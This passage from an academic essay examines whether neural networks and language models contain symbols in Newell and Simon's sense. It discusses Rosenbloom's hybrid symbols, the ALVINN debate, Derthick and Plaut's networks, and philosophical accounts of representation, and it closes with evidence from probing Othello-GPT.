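- Those networks are not physical symbol systems.

A supporter of the hypothesis who accepts that the networks are intelligent will conclude that they are symbol systems. A critic who accepts that they are intelligent but is confident that they are not symbol systems will reject the hypothesis. Someone else might accept the hypothesis, agree that the networks are not symbol systems, and deny that they are intelligent. Each position is consistent, so logic alone can't settle which is right.

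To choose between them, researchers need a test for symbols that does not rely on a network's intelligence. Biologists can test the cell doctrine by looking at a new organism under a microscope. If they instead inferred that it had cells from the fact that it was alive, no organism could count against the doctrine. Likewise, if intelligence were proof of symbols, no intelligent network could refute the hypothesis. Critics of the hypothesis also need such a test, because a network may have symbols even if nothing inside it looks like a list or a word.

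But once such a test exists, researchers can apply it directly to a network's states, so the argument from intelligence adds little. At most, it gives a supporter of the hypothesis a reason to keep looking if early tests find no symbols.

The hypothesis could be false even if intelligent networks contain symbols. A physical symbol system must meet all of Newell and Simon's requirements, including that expressions can be freely modified and that every process has an expression that designates it. An intelligent network that failed only one of these requirements would refute the hypothesis, but on the looser reading of the definition it could still contain symbols, meaning patterns that combine into structures and designate things.

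### Rosenbloom's revised hypothesis

Rosenbloom tries to avoid this standoff by changing the definition of a symbol. He considers it contentious whether networks have or need traditional symbols, and thinks resolving the question requires more evidence. In his revision, a symbol is an atom, meaning it contains no other atoms and is distinct from other atoms. Some symbols can also combine with others, designate something, or have a number attached that affects how the system processes them, but none of these is required. Rosenbloom calls a symbol with such a number a hybrid symbol.

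He then proposes replacing the original hypothesis with "Hybrid symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action." On this view, successful neural networks are evidence for the hypothesis because they are hybrid symbol systems.

One example is a small network that learns to give one word in response to another. It has six input units, two middle layers of three units each and six output units. A separate process turns each input word into six numbers. Rosenbloom treats each unit as a symbol and its activation as the number attached to it. The six input units and their activations form a structure that designates a word, such as "Allen", which in turn designates Allen Newell. According to Rosenbloom, the middle units designate processes, namely adding up the inputs and transforming the total, rather than people or words. The output units also designate these processes,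 and their activations become a word only when another process outside the network decodes them.

Rosenbloom's analysis makes the conclusion of the argument from intelligence easy to accept, but only by weakening it. Every network of this kind has distinct units with numbers attached, even one with random weights. It is also doubtful that the middle units designate anything. Rosenbloom says that a symbol that designates a process is not part of that process, but a middle unit doesn't seem to stand for an addition that happens elsewhere, since the addition takes place in the unit itself. In the list-processing example, by contrast, the name PRINT could sit in memory as data until RUN acted on it.

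Speed is a better reason for Rosenbloom's proposal. The proposal builds on the Common Model of Cognition, an attempt by several researchers to agree on what human-like thinking requires. That model attaches numbers to symbols because some statistical processing may have to happen on the same time scale as symbolic processing. If every statistical step took many symbolic steps, a purely symbolic system would be too slow, even though it could eventually compute the same result. Rosenbloom therefore also proposes a stricter hypothesis about cognitive architectures, the fixed structures and processes that produce a mind. He concludes that traditional symbol systems are not sufficient for such architectures, and leaves open whether they are necessary.

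None of this settles whether a transformer's activations are symbols in Newell and Simon's sense. Rosenbloom says that neural networks may be hybrid symbol systems without being classical ones.

### From behaviour to symbols

A more specific version of the argument from intelligence starts with particular abilities. Cognitive scientists long argued that human thought must be symbolic because people combine familiar ideas in new ways, understand sentences they have never met and learn quickly from a few examples. Symbolic systems explain these abilities well. If language models now have these abilities, one might conclude that they contain symbols too.

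Griffiths and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson. They argue that if neural networks show such abilities, the abilities are weak evidence for symbols in either humans or machines. Their argument covers compositionality, productivity and inductive biases.

Compositionality is the ability to build new thoughts from known parts, so that anyone who understands *dogs chase cats* can also understand *cats chase dogs*. Griffiths and colleagues report that larger scale and a method called meta-learning helped networks gain this ability, while new architectures alone did not provide it and even training on perfectly systematic data did not produce systematic generalisation. In meta-learning, a network practises generalising on many small tasks, each with its own examples and test. After this training, even small networks inferred and combined rules more like humans do. They also matched the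 variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models did, because people often use shortcuts that break the rules.

Productivity is the ability to produce and understand structures one has never encountered. In one study, about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Errors such as *the dog are barking* could account for some of this novelty, but the sentences were generally grammatical. Unlimited productivity is harder to demonstrate. Many standard networks have trouble with sequences longer than those they trained on, although special ways of encoding position can help. People also fail on long sentences with many nested clauses, and linguists usually attribute this to memory limits rather than a lack of productivity. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that some of the networks' failures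 should be explained the same way.

Inductive biases are whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the data. Someone who learns that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid might guess that "3,4 -> 5" is too, because the numbers continue in order, or might guess "3,4 -> 3", which reuses a character from the first string. Until recently, only symbolic models could reproduce human biases of this kind. But meta-learning has produced networks that learn formal languages from a few examples, and large language models can learn new tasks from a few examples in a prompt.

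The three cases differ in strength. Griffiths and colleagues admit that a gap in compositionality remains, though they say it is smaller than ever. Image-generating models sometimes attach a property to the wrong object or fail at rare combinations. Language models may write grammatical sentences that are false, so their productivity is more robust in syntax than in meaning. The case for human-like biases is the weakest, because language models train on trillions of words, whereas people learn a language from an estimated 10 million to 100 million. Language models trained on amounts closer to that range produce much less impressive results.

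The reasoning also has a gap, because the networks' abilities count against inferring symbols from behaviour only if the networks do not contain symbols. If they do, the behaviour was a good sign of symbols. Griffiths and colleagues recognise this possibility and conclude that support for symbols must come either from new kinds of evidence or from showing that networks produce these behaviours by implementing symbolic systems.

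To resolve this, Griffiths and colleagues propose using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses. Two machines might both correctly add any two numbers below 100, one by adding digits and carrying, the other by looking up the answer in a stored table. The rules of arithmetic describe the problem both machines solve, but only the first machine follows a step-by-step method. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that symbolic systems may similarly describe the problems that people and networks solve, while the procedures that approximate the solutions are not symbolic.

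Behaviour can still rule out some procedures. If both machines have to add numbers above 100, the one with the table will fail and the other may succeed. Similarly, novel sentences are evidence that a language model doesn't only retrieve sentences from its training data. But success on new cases doesn't show which of the remaining procedures a network uses. Experiments that change its internal states can provide more direct evidence.

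The training data makes the inference from behaviour still less certain. Language, mathematics and computer code all come from symbolic systems, and Griffiths and colleagues note that networks show symbolic abilities only after training on such data. A network could have learned to approximate the products of symbol use without using symbols internally, or it could have learned an internal symbol system because that was an efficient way to predict the data. Children also learn from people who use symbols, but without huge amounts of code. As of 2025, networks trained on about as much data as a child receives did not have strong symbolic abilities.

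## Symbols and signals

In the early 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University disagreed about whether a neural network that steered a vehicle contained symbols. They agreed on how the network steered but differed over how broadly to define "symbol".

### A network that followed roads

ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, was one of several systems that could steer a robot vehicle called Navlab. A video camera pointed at the road supplied a coarse picture, and each input unit received the brightness of one point in it. The input units fed a small layer of hidden units, which lie between a network's input and its output. The hidden units fed a row of output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the vehicle steered in the direction represented by the most active part of the row.

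Each hidden unit calculated a weighted sum of the brightness values. A unit with positive weights along a diagonal band on the left of the picture and negative weights elsewhere, for example, would have a high activation when a bright strip of road ran through that band. To train the network, a person drove the vehicle while the camera ran, and an algorithm adjusted the weights until the network's steering for each picture came close to the driver's.

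*Situated Action* (Vera and Simon, 1993) reports that this kind of network steered Navlab very successfully on real roads but could not choose a route. For that, the vehicle had a map and a separate navigation program, which took over from the network for decisions about how to reach the destination. Vera and Simon quote a 1991 paper in which Dean Pomerleau, who created ALVINN, and two colleagues described the problem. After a turn from a one-lane road onto a two-lane road, the system could not determine that it should switch to a different network. Pomerleau and his colleagues thought the networks needed a separate source of symbolic knowledge to plan and carry out a journey.

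Herbert Simon, who had proposed the hypothesis with Newell, and Alonso Vera were replying to the situated action movement, whose members held that people mostly respond directly to their surroundings, without internal symbols or plans. Vera and Simon argued that the machines this movement admired were full of symbols. They also described Navlab as a symbolic system, and said in a footnote that they believed its network was symbolic too. They gave no argument in the footnote, but their comments on other systems show what the argument would be.

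Vera and Simon held that a pattern is a symbol if it can designate or denote something, whatever it is made of. They thought the activation of a neuron could be a symbol as readily as a tiny magnetic field in a computer, and they counted the information in DNA as symbolic. A symbol also did not have to stand for one fixed object. A program that played a video game had an internal marker for "the bee that is chasing me", which could refer to different bees at different moments, and they called this a perfectly good symbol. By the same reasoning, a hidden unit in ALVINN could denote the left edge of whichever road the vehicle was on.

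The closest case to ALVINN in Vera and Simon's article is a group of robots that Rodney Brooks built to wander around an office. One layer of a robot's control system treated its sonar readings as forces pushing it away from obstacles. The layer added up the forces and, if the total was above a threshold, turned the robot in the direction of the push. Vera and Simon called these robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems" because they converted sensory information into symbols and used these to select symbols for movement. If that description fits the robots, it also fits a network that converts a picture into hidden activations and uses those to steer.

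In *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994) objected to this account of ALVINN, Pomerleau's network. They accused Vera and Simon of forcing it into an "already bulging symbolist tent" and stretching the hypothesis too far. They wanted to reconstruct the hypothesis with a different view of how networks represent things, rather than refute it.

### What the hypothesis would exclude

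Touretzky and Pomerleau objected that both halves of the hypothesis become too easy if almost any signal counts as a symbol. Symbol systems are universal machines, so only a dualist or some other kind of mystic could doubt that they are sufficient for intelligence. And every intelligent animal has nerves that carry signals, so symbols would also be necessary. The argument about necessity can be set out as follows:

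1. Any system with general intelligence has internal states that carry information and guide its behaviour.
2. Any internal state that carries information and guides behaviour is a symbol.
3. Any system with general intelligence therefore contains symbols.

Few people who build neural networks would deny the first statement. If the second is a definition, the conclusion holds for any intelligent machine, however it works, so no discovery about the machine's design could count against it. Similarly, if biologists called any small piece of matter a cell, no evidence could refute the cell doctrine, but they would no longer learn much about organisms from it.

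Clancey (1993), in a response to Vera and Simon also titled *Situated Action*, objected to the broad definition for a different reason. He called it a category error to treat structures in the brain as similar in kind to the symbols people create and use. His objection matters most to someone who wants to learn about brains by studying written symbols. The triviality objection is broader because it applies even if "symbol" is purely a technical term.

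Vera and Simon replied to Touretzky and Pomerleau in 1994, but their 1993 article already suggests two answers. One is that some of their opponents did deny the first statement. Vera and Simon understood some members of the situated action movement to believe that internal states had no effect on behaviour. Against these opponents, even a very broad claim about symbols is not trivial. But the claim then amounts to saying that intelligence requires internal representations, which most critics of the hypothesis accept.

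The hypothesis is about whole systems. In their conclusion, Vera and Simon require an intelligent system to build complex structures out of patterns, store and modify them in memory, take in new patterns through its senses, and compare patterns with one another. A machine with a single internal signal may contain a symbol in the broad sense and still meet almost none of these conditions. The hypothesis could therefore rule out many designs even if almost anything counted as a symbol.

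This answer saves the hypothesis but doesn't support the claim about ALVINN, since a network that only turns each picture into a steering direction doesn't build or store any structures. Vera and Simon also didn't apply it consistently. They called Brooks's robots orthodox symbol systems even though they noted that the robots did not keep information after using it. They also allowed that for events lasting a few milliseconds, researchers might prefer to talk about neurons rather than symbols. This concession suggests that the broad use of "symbol" is partly a choice of vocabulary.

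### A thermostat, a retinal cell and a hidden unit

The breadth of the definition is easiest to judge from very simple devices. Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, uses the example of a thermostat, which turns the furnace on if the room is colder than the chosen temperature and otherwise turns it off. This rule accurately describes the temperatures and the furnace and predicts what the device will do, but the thermostat contains no copy of the rule and nothing that reads one. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) also distinguishes between a device that people can describe with a rule and one that explicitly represents the rule.

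Touretzky pointed out that a single unit of a neural network can do the thermostat's job. The unit has a weight of 1 for the chosen temperature and −1 for the room temperature, and it turns the furnace on when the weighted sum is positive. With the dial at 20 degrees and the room at 18, the sum is 2 and the furnace comes on. When the room reaches 21 degrees, the sum is −1 and the furnace goes off. Touretzky concluded that the task does not require symbol processing. He thought that most networks of the time, especially those that learned from examples, did the same kind of thing with more inputs and more complicated boundaries.

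On the broad definition, though, the thermostat has a symbol. Something inside it, such as a metal strip that bends with heat, carries information about the temperature, and the furnace's behaviour depends on that temperature. A light-sensitive cell in the retina also qualifies, because its voltage varies with the light that falls on it and the animal's next action may depend on that light. A hidden unit in ALVINN qualifies too, because it carries information about the road and the steering depends on the road.

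Vera and Simon also required a system to compare patterns and act on the result. A strict reading of this condition could exclude ALVINN, Navlab's network, because it holds only one set of hidden activations at a time and has no process that compares one set with another. But Vera and Simon believed that the network was symbolic, so they must have meant something like a looser reading, in which different patterns only need to have different effects. That condition doesn't exclude the metal strip, the retinal cell or the hidden unit.

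Critics of the broad definition would call all three states signals. A signal is a physical quantity that carries information and drives behaviour, but it is not a token of a type that the system can reuse and combine. The table compares the three states with the address 10 from the list-processing example on four features that might distinguish symbols from signals.

| Feature | Metal strip | Retinal cell | ALVINN hidden unit | Address 10 |
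|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete types | no, it bends by degrees | no, its voltage varies by degrees | no, its activation varies by degrees | yes, there is no address between 10 and 11 |
| Arbitrary form | no, more heat always means more bend | no, its response is tied to light | no, its weights tie it to certain pictures | yes, any list could begin at cell 10 |
| Stability | changes with the room | changes with the light | changes with the next picture | lasts until a process changes it |
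| Free recombination | none | none | only with the same few units, through fixed weights | can go into any list |

### Stability and recombination

Newell and Simon required expressions to be stable, but ALVINN's hidden activations are not. Each new picture produces activations that replace the previous ones, even if the previous ones held information still needed for driving. If a sign at the start of a street marked it as closed, the hidden units would have no trace of the sign a few seconds later.

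Stability is less convincing, however, as a mark of symbols in general. A spoken word lasts less than a second and is still a token of a type, while a network's weights can stay the same for years without being symbols of anything. A symbol system needs some way to keep its expressions, but how long a state lasts doesn't show whether it is a symbol or a signal.

Recombination is a better guide to whether a representation is a symbol. *Symbol Structures in Connectionist Networks* (Touretzky and Derthick, 1987) lists several properties that make symbols powerful, including mobility. Symbols in Lisp are mobile because a program can easily copy their addresses. A copy of the address 10 leads to the same list wherever the program puts it. Copying an activation from one ALVINN hidden unit to another would not preserve its meaning in this way, because each unit has its own connections to the output.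 If one unit has an activation of 0.8 when the road bends left, the same 0.8 in its neighbour might mean that the road is wide.

Touretzky (1993), in *The Hearts of Symbols*, describes symbols as things whose composition produces systematic, combinatorial representations. He applies this to a network by Terry Regier that learned to detect spatial relations such as "above" and "into" in simple cartoons. A unit in the network output 1 when the relation was present. Touretzky thought the network contained no symbols, because it detected "above" but could not build larger representations from the result, such as one of a ball above a box that is above a table.

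A network can have units that stand for combinations without being able to form new combinations itself. Touretzky describes a criticism by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn of networks in which single units stand for whole statements. One unit might stand for P, another for Q and a third for "P and Q". A connection from the third unit to the first would let the network infer P from "P and Q". But the third unit does not contain P in a form the network can use, and the network can't form "P and Q and R" unless someone adds another unit. Touretzky accepts this criticism of such networks but denies that it applies to all networks that spread their representations over many units.

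He also gave an example of a task that seems to require recombination. If John goes into a restaurant where Mary works, people expect Mary to bring the menu and John to read it. They can form the same expectations about any two people, including two they have never heard of. A network that had only learned to associate certain pictures with certain responses, as ALVINN did, would need some further mechanism to put new people into the roles of customer and waitress.

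### Derthick and Plaut's networks

Derthick and Plaut (1986) compared several networks with Newell and Simon's definition of a physical symbol system in *Is Distributed Connectionism Compatible with the Physical Symbol System Hypothesis?* They focused mainly on distributed networks, in which only patterns across many units have a meaning. They thought a network can meet the requirement that its formal parts correspond directly to what they represent if each unit has a clear meaning. In a distributed network, the units follow exact rules but have no individual meaning, and the meaningful patterns need not interact according to exact rules.

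Derthick and Plaut chose three requirements as the most important for their purpose: a symbol may designate any expression, every process has expressions that designate it, and the number of expressions is essentially unbounded.

One network, built by David Touretzky and Geoffrey Hinton in 1985, met the definition. It ran a production system, a program whose rules add items to memory or delete them when certain items are present. Each rule had its own set of units, connected to the units that represented the items it matched and changed. Derthick and Plaut concluded that the rules were a real level of organisation in the machine, not just a convenient description. They joked that anyone who insisted on distinguishing this network from an ordinary symbolic program because of its units had fallen into the "Touretzky tarpit", a play on the Turing tar-pit.

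A network by David Rumelhart and James McClelland learned to turn the present tense of English verbs into the past tense. An encoding step broke the sound of each verb into many overlapping features, each describing a sound together with its neighbours. Every input feature had a connection to every output feature, and training changed the strengths of these connections. The trained network could add *-ed* to verbs outside its training data, and could also change *sing* to *sang* and *build* to *built*.

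The network contained no rules, although linguists would describe this behaviour with rules and exceptions. Each feature of the present tense supported some features of the past tense and suppressed others, and thousands of these small influences together produced the right form. Derthick and Plaut concluded that the network did not meet the requirement about processes, because it had no expression that designated a process, such as adding *-ed*. It was compatible only with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which symbols can explain intelligent behaviour but do not necessarily produce it.

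During training, the same network did not fit even the weaker version. Like children, it first learned past tenses as separate words, then applied a few rules too widely, and finally handled both regular and irregular verbs correctly. It moved between stages gradually, and a child between stages may use several past forms of one verb in a single conversation. Rules do not explain this well. Derthick and Plaut admitted that a huge set of tiny, interacting rules might reproduce it, but it would be hard to say what any one rule was doing, and the explanation would be no simpler than the network.

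The networks also differ on the requirement for an unbounded number of expressions. In the past-tense network, all the knowledge is in a fixed set of connections. Training can change the connections, but Derthick and Plaut did not think this counted, because training changes the machine itself and is not an operation that the machine controls. The production system could store something new without training by putting it into the activations of its memory units, where the rules could act on it. Derthick and Plaut therefore thought the system was universal exactly where it separated its data from the processes that used the data.

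A transformer falls between these cases. Like the production system, it can store new items in its activations without further training. But nobody assigned groups of its units to particular rules, so experiments are needed to determine whether anything in it designates its processes.

Derthick and Plaut tested whole machines, so their results do not settle whether any single pattern is a symbol. If nothing is a symbol outside a full symbol system, the past-tense network has no symbols. On the looser reading, a pattern for *sing* might still be one, since the rest of the network uses it to produce *sang*. Derthick and Plaut acknowledged that another formulation of symbol systems might include the networks they had excluded. They also thought a full theory of intelligence might need both symbol systems and networks without symbols, because such networks generalised naturally to new cases but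 were not universal.

### Two vectors for one word

Derthick and Plaut described a symbol as a "discrete, identifiable physical pattern". Newell and Simon's definition requires only a physical pattern, but a symbol has to have tokens, so there must be some way to tell which patterns are tokens of the same type.

Suppose that a network's usual vector for *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3], and that it produces [2.1, −0.2] for *dogs* in one sentence and [1.8, −0.4] in another. These two vectors are about 0.36 apart, and each is less than 0.25 from the usual one. The usual vector for *jump*, [0.6, 1.8], is about 2.5 from the usual vector for *dogs*. The two vectors produced for *dogs* look like tokens of one type, and there are several possible reasons to say that they are.

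A researcher might decide that any vector within 0.5 of [2.0, −0.3] is a token of *dogs*. The distance has to be measured from a fixed point. If any two vectors within 0.5 of each other counted as the same type, then [2.0, −0.3] and [2.4, −0.3] would be the same type, and so would [2.4, −0.3] and [2.8, −0.3], but [2.0, −0.3] and [2.8, −0.3] would not. Even with a fixed point, the threshold is still the researcher's choice, and the network may not treat a distance of 0.5 as special.

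The network could instead have its own threshold. For example, a unit could subtract the second number from the first and output 1 if the result is more than 1, and 0 otherwise. It would output 1 for both *dogs* vectors, which give 2.3 and 2.2, and 0 for *jump*, which gives −1.2. The difference between the two *dogs* vectors can't affect anything that depends only on this unit's output. Digital hardware similarly treats a range of voltages as one digit.

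Another possibility is an attractor, a state that a network moves towards from any nearby state. Suppose each update moves the network's vector halfway to the nearest usual one. After five updates, the two vectors for *dogs* are only about 0.01 apart. An attractor can also remove errors that build up when a network copies a vector many times. Touretzky and Hinton's production system worked partly in this way, with groups of units settling into stable patterns that represented items in memory. A standard transformer sends its vectors through a fixed series of blocks instead of repeating one update until they settle, so any similar effect would have to come from what the blocks have learned to do.

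Finally, the two vectors might count as the same type because the rest of the network treats them identically. How strict this criterion is depends on which part of the network one considers. Suppose the score for *bark* as the next word is the first number plus half the second, so the two vectors give scores of 2.0 and 1.6. If the only other possible word has a score of 0, the probability of *bark* is about 0.88 for the first vector and 0.83 for the second. A program that always selects the most likely word will choose *bark* both times, while one that samples words according to their probabilities will choose it slightly more often for the first vector.

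A threshold unit or an attractor helps make two vectors tokens of one type because it leads later computation to treat them alike. A line that a researcher draws to group vectors does not change how the network treats them. Because type depends on this treatment, two vectors can be of the same type for one process and not for another, just as Newell held that a pattern designates something only relative to a process.

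The difference between the vectors might carry information, however. Touretzky noted that in a network Jeffrey Elman built, the representation of a word varied with its context, unlike a mark on a Turing machine's tape, which looks the same everywhere, and suggested that a "symbol" in such a trained network is a cluster of points in a continuous space. If [2.1, −0.2] occurs when the dogs are doing something and [1.8, −0.4] when something is happening to them, the variation within the cluster carries information about their role. Researchers could test this by replacing one vector with the other and checking whether the network then confuses who did what. If it does, the vector is better understood as an expression, with one part for dogs and another for their role.

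Types are much less useful in ALVINN. When the road moves slightly to the left in the picture, the vehicle should steer slightly further left, so small differences in the hidden activations ought to have small effects on the steering. If the activations were limited to a few discrete types, the vehicle would jerk from one direction to another. This is a reason to call the activations signals.

### Similar vectors and arbitrary form

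*The Symbol Grounding Problem* defines a symbol system as consisting of "arbitrary" physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or holes in a tape. A token is arbitrary if its form has no connection with what it stands for. For example, the word *dogs* does not resemble a dog, and it is no more like *wolves* than like *teapots*.

Vectors in a network usually differ from symbols in how they represent similarity. Touretzky describes the patterns in distributed networks as points in a space, where nearby points have similar effects. A programmer can also record in an ordinary symbolic program that dogs resemble wolves, but in a network the similarity affects behaviour directly, through the network's calculations.

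Suppose the vector for *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3], for *cats* [1.8, −0.1] and for *teapots* [−1.0, 1.5]. A unit that detects animals might depend only on the first number and respond whenever it is positive. If the network then learns a vector for *wolves* near the one for *dogs*, say [1.9, −0.4], the unit will correctly respond to wolves without further training. But swapping the vectors for *cats* and *teapots* would make the unit misclassify both. A list-processing program, by contrast, can move the list about cats to the address where the list about teapots used to be, and PRINT will work as before as long as the program updates every reference.

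The particular numbers are still partly arbitrary. Rotating all the vectors by 90 degrees would change *dogs* to [0.3, 2.0], and a unit that used the second number would then give the same results as before. But the network cannot freely change how close the vectors are to one another.

Symbols in the everyday sense can also be close to one another when they stand for similar things. In the Dewey Decimal system, which many libraries use to arrange their shelves, dogs are 636.7 and cats are 636.8, so readers can use the numbers to find books about similar animals. The numbers are clearly symbols, even though their order carries some information about the subjects they stand for.

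Touretzky thought it was a mistake to assume that the symbols in people's heads are like arbitrary marks on a tape. He argued that the most important things people do with symbols involve analogy, association and reference. People speak of artichoke hearts and the heart of an argument because these are central or vital in roughly the way a heart is. A vector for *heart* close to the vectors for *central* and *vital* might make it easier to extend the word in this way, while an arbitrary token would not help.

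Newell and Simon's 1976 definition requires that a symbol can be used to designate any expression. The symbol's form need not be arbitrary, and it may resemble other symbols. Dewey numbers would meet this requirement if a library could assign them to any subject, even if it always gave similar subjects nearby numbers. The vector for *cats* in the example is more restricted, because the unit that detects animals will respond to it whatever it is used to designate. A network whose only patterns were word vectors of this kind would fail the requirement. A network could meet it if it also had patterns that could designate different things in different sentences.

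## Representation and grounding

A symbol in Newell and Simon's sense has to designate something, so a network state that represents nothing is a poor candidate. But nobody assigns meanings to individual activations, and a list of numbers does not appear to be about anything. Philosophers face the same puzzle with neurons. They call the representing state the vehicle and what it represents the content, and they disagree about what gives a vehicle its content.

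Grammatical number, the difference between *dog* and *dogs*, is a convenient test case. An English verb has to agree with its subject, so *the dogs near the gate* continues with *bark* and *the dog near the gate* with *barks*. Suppose a transformer's vectors have a direction along which plural nouns usually get a positive value and singular nouns a negative one. Attention carries this value to the position just before the verb, where later blocks use it to raise the score of *bark* or *barks*. Philosophers disagree about what else, if anything, must be true for this value to represent the noun's number.

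### Information and error

Fred Dretske based his account, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), on the kind of correlation that lets smoke carry information about fire. On his strict definition, a state carries the information that a noun is plural only if, given the state, the noun is certain to be plural. A weaker measure is mutual information, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines as

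I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y.

Suppose a researcher checks 100 nouns, half of them plural, and finds a positive value for 45 of the plural nouns and 5 of the singular ones. Knowing only that half the nouns are plural leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether a given noun is plural. Knowing the sign of its value as well reduces that uncertainty to about 0.47 bits, so the sign carries about 0.53 bits of information about whether the noun is plural. By Dretske's standard, a positive value does not carry the information that the noun is plural, because 5 of the 50 nouns with positive values are singular.

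Carrying information is too common to explain representation by itself. The plural value also carries information about whether the noun ends in *s* and about the form of the next verb. Correlation also fails to explain how a representation can be wrong. Suppose the five singular nouns with positive values are words like *lens* and *bus*, which look plural. If the value represents whatever it correlates with best, it may represent "plural or ending in *s*", in which case a positive value for *lens* is correct. But if the network then writes *the lens crack*, it has clearly made an error.

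Dretske later appealed to functions to allow for error, and Ruth Millikan had already made them central to her account in 1984. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, and it keeps that function even when it fails. For Millikan, what a state represents depends mainly on the mechanism that uses it. Its content is the condition that held in the past cases where the mechanism's success explains why it still exists.

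In a trained network, learning takes the place of evolution. Training preserved the weights that produce and use the plural value because the noun was usually plural when the value was positive, so *bark* was usually the right verb. The value therefore has the function of tracking plural nouns, and it misrepresents *lens* as plural. Nicholas Shea's 2018 account also fits this case. Harding explains in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that, on Shea's account, a state represents what it correlates with if the correlation helps explain how the system performs a task that selection or learning has stabilised.

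A representation's function narrows down its content but may not settle it. A positive value also predicts that the next verb will have no final *s*, and training rewards predicting the next word, so the value could represent the coming verb instead of the noun. The noun is probably the better choice, since the prediction succeeds because the noun is plural, but a researcher could not infer this from the training objective.

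Frances Egan thinks it is a mistake, in such disputes, to expect each internal state to have one correct content. On her deflationary view, a computational theory describes a mathematical function and the physical states that compute it. In the example, the network adds up certain entries of the noun's vector and uses the total to score two verbs. The statement that the total represents plurality is a gloss, a comment that connects the calculation to the ability someone wants to explain. A linguist studying agreement may find "plural" the most useful gloss, while an engineer who wants to fix the network's error on *the lens crack* may prefer "ends in *s*". Egan accepts that the states are real and cause behaviour, but she denies that a further natural relation determines their content.

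### Ramsey's demand

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey demands that anyone who calls a state a representation show more than a correlation and a function. They must also explain what role the state plays in the system as a representation. The tension in a bicycle's brake cable varies with how hard the rider squeezes the lever, and an engineer put the cable there for that purpose. But the cable only transmits a pull, so calling its tension a representation of the squeeze adds nothing to our understanding of how the bicycle stops.

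A map, by contrast, meets the requirement, because a traveller can use its layout as a stand-in for the city's and work out a route that nobody has tried before. The plural value looks more like the cable, because the noun raises or lowers it and it then shifts the verb towards singular or plural.

Ramsey particularly doubted that distributed networks contain representations, because when the same weights take part in every response, no portion of them has the function of representing any one item. Saying that the weights jointly represent everything the network has learned may only restate that the network tends to respond in certain ways. Hidden units that only respond to some inputs and pass on the effect are little better candidates by his standard. Yetman quotes Ramsey's 2017 complaint that the representational theory of mind was becoming a "causally relevant to the processing theory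 of mind".

Yetman wants an account of language models that avoids this complaint. He proposes four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent a feature:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can use that information.
- Using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that small changes in circumstances do not upset.
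- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

The conditions exclude much of the information an object carries. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but the map does not represent the ink, because nothing the traveller does depends on that information. The plural value meets the conditions only if the network uses it to choose the right verb in many kinds of sentence, including those with several words between noun and verb.

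But the brake cable also seems to meet the four conditions. Its tension carries information about the squeeze, the bicycle can use that information, and the brakes respond properly on wet and dry roads because of it. Yetman could accept this and say that representation is common. Ramsey would presumably answer that the conditions still let in states that only pass on an effect. If he is right, a network state could meet all four and be only a signal.

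### The evidence from language models

Harding's conditions for representation in language-processing networks are similar, but add the possibility of error. A pattern of activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and an activation must be able, in principle, to misrepresent the property. In one of her invented examples, the transformer BERT wrongly classifies *John danced waltzes across the room* as ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that the network treated *waltzes* as a verb. True or not, this explanation makes sense only if some state of BERT can represent, and misrepresent, a word's part of speech.

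Yetman rejects the requirement that a representation be capable of error, arguing that accuracy alone does not explain success. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably fail, and one whose map is correct only for the highways will do well by staying on them. His examples are sound, but the requirement also helps determine what a representation represents. Without the possibility of error, it is hard to say why the plural value represents plural nouns and not nouns that are "plural or ending in *s*".

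Harding and Yetman also disagree about whether a representation must play a role in more than one task. Harding would say that the plural value represents number for the task of choosing verbs. For Yetman, a representation should help explain a range of behaviour, as a map helps with journeys between any two points in a city. If the plural value also led the network to continue with *they* instead of *it*, there would be more reason to say that the value represents number and doesn't just trigger a verb form.

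Both accounts need evidence that language models have such states. The main alternative Yetman considers is that a model works like the adding machine with a stored table, which can return only the answers in the table.

Othello-GPT is his best evidence against this alternative. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on millions of transcripts of the board game Othello. The transcripts listed moves, such as A4 or E6, but did not include the rules or a description of the board. The trained network made legal moves 99.99% of the time. When Li and colleagues trained it again on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on a standard test set, which a table of remembered games could not have done.

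Neel Nanda and colleagues later studied the network with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a feature from a network's activations. A linear probe could predict whether each square held the current player's piece, the opponent's piece or nothing. When they changed the activations to switch the owner of one piece, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The states therefore influenced the network's predictions as well as correlating with the board. They also come closer to meeting Ramsey's requirement, since the network used a stand-in for the whole board to choose among many moves. The network did not always rely on this stand-in. Late in a game, when almost every empty square is a legal move, it often computed its next move before it had computed the board state.

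Yetman also cites an experiment on colours by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. They gave a pretrained model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, then asked it to name codes from another part of the spectrum. The correct name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time. When the researchers rotated the colour space, so that every code had a new name but the distances between colours stayed the same, the figure was 36%. With randomly scrambled pairs, it was 13%. The model had probably not seen the rotated pairs before, so it seems to have used the structure of colour space. But the success rate is modest, and the experiment measured only behaviour.

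Yetman warns that behaviour does not establish which procedure produced it. A driver who finds her way to a school from an unfamiliar place may have used a map, but she may also have tried every possible road, or turned right whenever she could and arrived by chance.

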